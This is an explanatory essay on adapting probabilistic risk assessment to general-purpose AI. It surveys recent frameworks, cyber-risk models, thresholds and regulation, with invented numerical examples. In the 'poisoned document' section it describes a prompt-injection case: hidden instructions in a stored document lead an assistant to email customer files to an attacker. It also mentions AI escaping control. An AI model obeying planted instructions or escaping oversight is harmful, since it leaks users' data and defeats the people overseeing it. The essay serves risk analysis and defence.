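The invented shutdown model has only one task, so its owner and a regulator can at least agree on what to test. Since 2025, several research groups have also tried to calculate the risk from general-purpose models, which underlie chatbots and software agents, even though these models have no fixed task. The groups use event trees, fault trees and expert estimates, methods borrowed from nuclear analysts.

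### What changes with a general-purpose model

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that answers questions, reads customers' documents, writes code and sends email. Like the reactor, the assistant and all the numbers about it are invented.

Customers decide what to use the assistant for, so analysts can't list everything it will be asked to do. Some harmful outputs are also accurate, so a list of wrong outputs would leave them out. For example, a correct explanation of how to pick a lock is as useful to a burglar as to a locksmith. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, call this a "competence-based" hazard. In an "incompetence-based" hazard, the system tries to do something useful and gets it wrong. They expect competence-based hazards to cause the greater harm.

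Much of the harm also becomes visible only after it has spread through society. In one of their examples, a diagnostic system is slightly biased against one group of patients. The errors add up, other hospitals adopt similar systems, and doctors adjust their practice to fit. Eventually the whole group gets worse care, although no single diagnosis would have looked like an accident.

People also misuse AI on purpose, and unlike earthquakes in a reactor's risk assessment, they react to safeguards. Fraudsters, for example, look for the easiest victims. Suppose they use the assistant to attempt 1,000 email scams a year, of which 2% succeed, and 1,000 phone scams, of which 1% succeed, for a total of 30 successful scams. An analyst who assumes a fixed number of phone scams would calculate that blocking the email scams leaves 10 successful scams. If the fraudsters instead make all 2,000 attempts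 by phone, 20 succeed, and the safeguard prevents half as many scams as calculated.

The system's behavior may also change, because it is retrained or because it finds a way around a restriction. Wisakanto and colleagues compare the analyst's task to modeling a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

### The PRA for AI framework

Wisakanto and colleagues, at the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment, wanted assessors to look beyond the few dangers that everyone already discusses. Their framework starts from a taxonomy of "aspects" of an AI system and its surroundings, in four categories:

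| Category | What it covers | Example from the invented assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capabilities | What the system can do | Planning a series of steps |
| Domain knowledge | What it knows | Weaknesses in common software |
| Affordances | What lets it act on its surroundings | Permission to send email |
| Impact domains | Where the harm occurs | Customers' privacy |

Each category divides into groups, then aspects, then clusters of hazards, and finally individual hazards. Assessors treat each aspect in turn as the bottleneck. They hold everything else fixed, raise that aspect to its highest plausible level, and consider what new harm becomes possible. For the permission to send email, they would imagine an assistant that could write to anyone, any number of times. They look for harm from both the system's competence and its incompetence. A more thorough assessment also covers pairs of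 aspects. For instance, knowledge of software weaknesses is more dangerous in a system that can also run code.

The framework is a spreadsheet, and user testing had only begun when the paper came out. An organization picks the depth of the assessment before starting, and the quickest versions cover only groups of aspects. Wisakanto and colleagues chose breadth over depth, reasoning that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often worth more than an excellent answer to the wrong one.

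### A poisoned document

Assessors next trace how an aspect could lead to harm. One of the framework's examples fits the invented assistant, which can add outside documents to the collection it consults when answering questions. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions, and the assistant stores it. Weeks later, an employee asks a routine question, and the assistant retrieves the document, follows the instructions and emails customer files to the attacker.

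That is forward tracing, which goes from an aspect of the system to a harm. Assessors also trace backward, starting from the leaked files and asking what else could have leaked them. They might realize that the assistant could write a program that leaves the files in a public folder. This pathway needs no attacker and no planted document, so nobody would have found it by tracing forward from the document collection.

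Wisakanto and colleagues ask for bands instead of exact probabilities, because exact figures would suggest more knowledge than anyone has about unprecedented events. For a single customer of the assistant, the bands might be:

| Step | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| An attacker plants a document during the year | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| The assistant stores it and nobody notices | 1 in 10 to 1 |
| The assistant retrieves it and sends the files | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |

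Multiplying the low ends gives 10⁻⁵ a year, and multiplying the high ends gives 10⁻². The product therefore spans a factor of 1,000, although each band spans only a factor of 10. If the assistant has 10,000 customers, the expected number of leaks is between one a decade and about two a week. The true values are unlikely to all be at the same end of their bands, but a single mistaken belief, such as too much faith in the company's filters, could make two of the estimates wrong in the same direction.

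The expected number of leaks also doesn't show whether they share a cause. The leaks will be spread over the year if attackers target customers one by one, but thousands could happen on the same afternoon if attackers put the instructions on a public web page that every copy of the assistant reads. The second case belongs in a higher severity band, even if the average is the same.

The framework has six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and a separate scale for likelihood. When team members' estimates differ widely, they compare their reasoning and then keep the highest reasonable estimate, to avoid understating the risk. The final report card gives combined estimates for different categories of risk. It comes with a table that counts scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the assumptions and evidence behind each scenario. Wisakanto and colleagues advise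 against reducing the estimates to one number for the whole system, since this would hide which kinds of harm are likely.

### What the taxonomy guarantees

A completed assessment shows that somebody considered every aspect at the chosen level of detail. This is useful because a team that only brainstormed might never have thought about the assistant's email permission. But Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm. They aim for comprehensive coverage only at the upper levels of the taxonomy, and offer the individual hazards as examples for assessors to add to.

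The main gap is in covering combinations of aspects. A taxonomy of 60 aspects would have 1,770 pairs and 34,220 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues therefore suggest using known and imagined threats to consider larger combinations, instead of working through them all. The poisoned-document attack works only if the assistant can read outside documents, open customer files and send email. An assessor who considered these affordances only in pairs could miss it.

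Wisakanto and colleagues also intended the categories to overlap, so that a hazard missed under one heading might turn up under another. But the poisoned document could then appear under data handling, software weaknesses, email and privacy. Unless someone merges the entries, a tally would count it four times while omitting other hazards.

### From 560 combinations to nine scenarios

Researchers at SaferAI and their collaborators took the opposite approach and modeled a few scenarios in detail. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to cyberattacks.

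Murray and colleagues describe an attack by its actor, target and method. They combined existing lists of each to get about 560 combinations. For the cyber study, they kept scenarios that were realistic, had been common in the past and seemed likely to get worse with AI. They then removed near-duplicates, which left nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

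For each scenario, the expected annual loss is

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Suppose 200 criminal groups each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $1 million in damage. The expected annual loss is $100 million. Now suppose AI raises the number of groups to 300, the attempts per group to 12, the success rate to 8% and the damage per success to $1.2 million. The expected loss rises to about $346 million. No single factor has grown by more than 60%, but together they have multiplied the loss by about 3.5. Errors multiply in the same way, so if the estimate of each factor were 50% too high, the estimated loss would be about five times the true value.

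The probability of success is the product of the probabilities of successive steps, such as getting into a network and moving through it. Murray and colleagues took the steps from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' tactics, and asked for the probability of each step given that the previous one had succeeded. When a step could be completed in several ways, they combined those ways with an OR gate. Such a gate normally includes a "leak" term for unmodeled ways, much like the event for unknown causes that Everett and Dezfuli add to a fault tree, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity. If an attacker has two modeled ways in and each works 20% of the time, the probability of getting in is 36%. With a 10% leak term, it would be about 42%.

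More detail can therefore make a model less complete. An expert who estimates how often criminals get into company networks can draw on every break-in they know about, including some by unusual routes. Once the analysts divide the question into separate routes, the estimate no longer covers the unusual ones. Murray and colleagues recognize this, and avoid splitting a step when the choice of routes would introduce more error than it removes.

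### Turning test scores into probabilities

The next step is to estimate how much AI changes each factor. The cyber study used tasks from Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles ranked by how quickly the fastest human team solved them, and BountyBench, which has 40 real software vulnerabilities. The researchers picked five tasks of increasing difficulty from each. They asked experts to imagine that a given task was the hardest an AI could solve, and to estimate, for example, how likely criminals with full access to that AI would be to get into a network.

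Each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay within that range. After a group discussion, they all estimated again. A single scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine agreed to take part, so the study could cover only one scenario this way, a ransomware attack on a small company. For the other eight scenarios, a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, played five different experts.

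Each run of a Monte Carlo simulation then picked one expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the loss. Using one expert per run keeps each set of assumptions consistent. The output is a range for the average annual loss, so it is open to Kaplan and Garrick's objection that an average doesn't distinguish frequent small losses from a rare catastrophe.

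### How far apart the estimates were

The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about probabilities. Their disagreement over quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. One expert gave a figure that was a third of the estimate for a world without AI, apparently because they had overlooked that estimate. Another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability.

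Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they arguably should have. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 and varied from 0.08 to 0.8 between experts. Some experts were probably overconfident, although the group average could also have been wrong.

For the scenario that both the human experts and the language model estimated, the model's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, and never more than 15% away. But its estimates of quantities were as much as 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the experts' estimate of how much AI increased the total risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's. Only the language model estimated the other eight scenarios, and one human expert checked its figures for implausible values.

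In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI available in October 2025 increased the calculated risk, most of all for amateur phishing. In the other two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the calculated risk fell. The language model's explanation was that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. Murray and colleagues found a second reason in how it expressed uncertainty. For quantities, they calculated the average from the lowest value a, the best guess m and the highest value b as

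(a + 4m + b) / 6.

Suppose the low, best and high estimates without AI are 1, 2 and 21. Their average is 5 if the best estimate gets four times the weight of each of the others. With AI, the language model's estimates are 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and the same weighting gives 2.5. The best estimate has gone up, but the average has halved because the new range leaves out the small chance of a very large loss. At least part of the calculated drop in risk may therefore be an artifact of the narrower range.

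The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions, but hope that publishing them will help experts see where they disagree. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad numbers in a model, they gave one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified. The expert objected to all three. This result is reassuring about large errors, but the test involved only one reviewer and three falsified numbers.

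### Bayesian networks and thresholds

AI companies usually decide when a model needs stronger safeguards based on what it can do. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compared the companies' published criteria. Most were qualitative, such as the ability to "significantly enhance" sophisticated attacks. The startup Magic's criterion came closer to being measurable, because it included cutting an expert attacker's cost of finding new vulnerabilities at least tenfold. Jackson and colleagues argue that thresholds should be quantitative and should reflect the harm a model would cause as well as its abilities.

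They propose calculating that harm with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and the arrows show which quantities depend on which. Whether a phishing email succeeds might depend on how convincing it is, whether a filter catches it and how well the company trains its staff. When new evidence arrives, the network updates the probabilities. For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the invented assistant gives phishers substantial help. A test for this is positive 80% of the time if the assistant does give such help and 20% of the time if it doesn't. After one positive result, the chance is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 31%.

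Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network for their calculations, so the approaches differ mainly in what the network includes. The SaferAI models follow one kind of attack step by step and leave out defenders' responses. Jackson and colleagues start from the wider situation and include defenses as nodes, which is better suited to judging whether a threshold has been crossed. They used phishing as a case study but did not propose a definitive threshold.

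A yes-or-no node in a Bayesian network needs 32 probabilities if it has five yes-or-no causes, and 1,024 if it has ten. A standard Bayesian network also can't contain loops, so it can't directly represent a cycle in which attackers adapt to a new filter, defenders update it, and attackers adapt again.

Both approaches have to account for abilities that tend to occur together. Suppose an attack has three steps, and an AI has a 50% chance of being able to do each. If the abilities are independent, the chance that it can do all three is 12.5%. If an AI that can do one can always do the others, the chance is 50%. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and there is rarely enough data to estimate the correlation for even a few of those pairs.

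### When the total is a lower bound

The people behind both approaches took part in a workshop of 22 experts that led to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). The paper suggests that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds on risk, because they cover only a fraction of the possible scenarios. Such estimates can help people rank safeguards or find the most important pathways, but they are less suitable for showing that a system is safe, which requires an upper bound or a worst case.

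As with a reactor's PRA, though, the calculated total is a lower bound only if any overestimate of the listed risk is smaller than the omitted risk. Suppose analysts calculate a loss of $100 million a year by assuming that no safeguard works, when safeguards actually prevent half of it. The listed scenarios then cost $50 million a year. If the omitted scenarios cost $30 million, the true total is $80 million, and the calculated figure is too high. If they cost $200 million, the true total is $250 million, and the calculated figure is far too low.

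The cyber study contains choices that push in both directions:

| Choice | Likely effect on the calculated risk |
| --- | --- |
| Attackers have unrestricted use of the AI | Too high, if safeguards stop some of them |
| Defenders don't respond | Too high, if they improve their defenses |
| Nine scenarios represent all attacks | Too low |
| Entirely new kinds of attack are left out | Too low |
| Rare, enormous losses have no separate model | Probably too low |
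| A language model replaces experts in eight scenarios | Possibly too low |

Murray and colleagues made the first two choices because they judged that determined attackers could get around most safeguards and were likely to adopt AI faster than defenders. Both reasons may weaken with time. The overall direction of the error is therefore unknown, and the study does not support calling the result a lower bound.

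Murray and colleagues defend their focus on familiar attacks by saying that they look only 12 months ahead, a period in which new kinds of attack should be a small share of the total. Events in 2025 make this argument less reassuring. Jackson and colleagues describe a criminal with little technical skill who used an AI coding agent early that year to extort 17 organizations in a month. By November, Anthropic had found a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

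A risk model may rank safeguards correctly even if its estimate of total damage is badly wrong. The workshop paper points out that two models can give different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same safeguard as most helpful. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend building several models on different assumptions and comparing them, as climate scientists do. Matching results would be weaker evidence if all the models relied on the same few experts and the same two sets of test tasks. The ranking may also be wrong if attackers switch methods, as the fraudsters did.

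### Doubts about the method

Khlaaf's objection that risk is intractable to evaluate for a system with no defined domain applies fully to general-purpose AI. Jackson and colleagues largely accept it, and cite her to support the view that classical PRA, which assumes that analysts can identify most failure modes in advance, fits language models poorly without substantial adaptation.

One reply is that a scenario model of misuse requires an estimate of how often attackers succeed, for which at least some records exist, rather than a list of the AI's internal failures. This works fairly well for ransomware but less well for an AI that escapes its developers' control, because there are no past cases to supply a baseline. A developer could also define a domain by assessing one use at a time, such as summarizing contracts for a law firm, but that would no longer be an assessment of a general-purpose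 product.

Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, divide risk into the hazard, the people and things exposed to it, and how vulnerable they are. They argue that the risk of general-purpose and experimental systems is often hard to analyze, both before and after release. A flaw in the invented assistant is the same hazard whether 10 small customers or 10,000 hospitals are exposed to it, but the exposure is very different, and the developer may not know who the customers will be.

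The usual answer is to keep revising the estimate. Workshop participants generally wanted revisions after important changes, such as the release of a much more capable model or the discovery of a new kind of attack, as well as on fixed dates. But revising the estimate requires data on what happened, and databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part. The estimates also need attacks carried out without AI as a baseline, and these will get harder to find as AI becomes part of ordinary work.

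Nobody can check a model of catastrophes against catastrophes that haven't happened, so Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of it, for example with experiments that measure how much a novice hacker improves when given an AI. They are also uneasy about using language models as experts, because the estimates then come from the same kind of system being assessed. The replies to these doubts seem good enough to justify building the models and arguing about their contents, but not to justify much confidence in a total risk estimate.

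### Guarantees for the worst outcomes

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, examined how five safety-critical industries use risk models and concluded that AI needs both deterministic and probabilistic methods. Developers would have to provide guarantees against events that are unacceptable at any probability, and estimate probabilities for everything else. Nuclear regulators do something similar when they require a plant to survive an assumed failure of both shutdown channels, however rare that failure is calculated to be.

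It is easiest to guarantee that an AI system won't take a dangerous action when the action has to pass through a simple mechanism. Suppose an AI agent runs laboratory experiments and can order DNA from a supplier. If the ordering system accepts only sequences from an approved list, the agent can't use it to order a pathogen, however it was trained and whoever instructs it. Engineers can check the list and the few lines of code that enforce it.

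The same agent could print a dangerous sequence on a screen, and a person could order it elsewhere. Ruling that out would require a proof that covers every text the model might produce, and nobody knows how to produce one for a large trained model. Touzet and colleagues describe AI as "grown, not designed", and note that it lacks the guarantees that are routine for technologies built from first principles. They therefore see research on verifiable safety as a necessary part of risk management. Until that research succeeds, their proposal gives strong protection against what an AI can do through equipment but much weaker protection against what it can tell people.

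### What the law requires

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, covers the developers of the most advanced models. According to Jackson and colleagues, these developers must define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and publish their risk assessments and the measures they take in response. A risk is catastrophic if it could plausibly contribute to an event that causes more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies a severity but no acceptable probability, so a developer that calculates a 1 in 100 annual chance of such an event and one that calculates 1 in a million could both be complying with the law. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to disclose how they deal with severe harms and to report critical safety incidents.

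The European Union goes further in prescribing methods. Its AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out how companies that sign it can meet them. The Code names four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must estimate these risks and, under Measure 3.3, model them.

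The Code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and Jackson and colleagues report that experts haven't agreed on a definition. A company that filled in the spreadsheet from Wisakanto and colleagues would have broad coverage and rough bands, while one that followed Murray and colleagues would have a range of dollar losses for a handful of attacks. Both could presumably argue that they had complied, and a regulator would have no simple way to compare the results.
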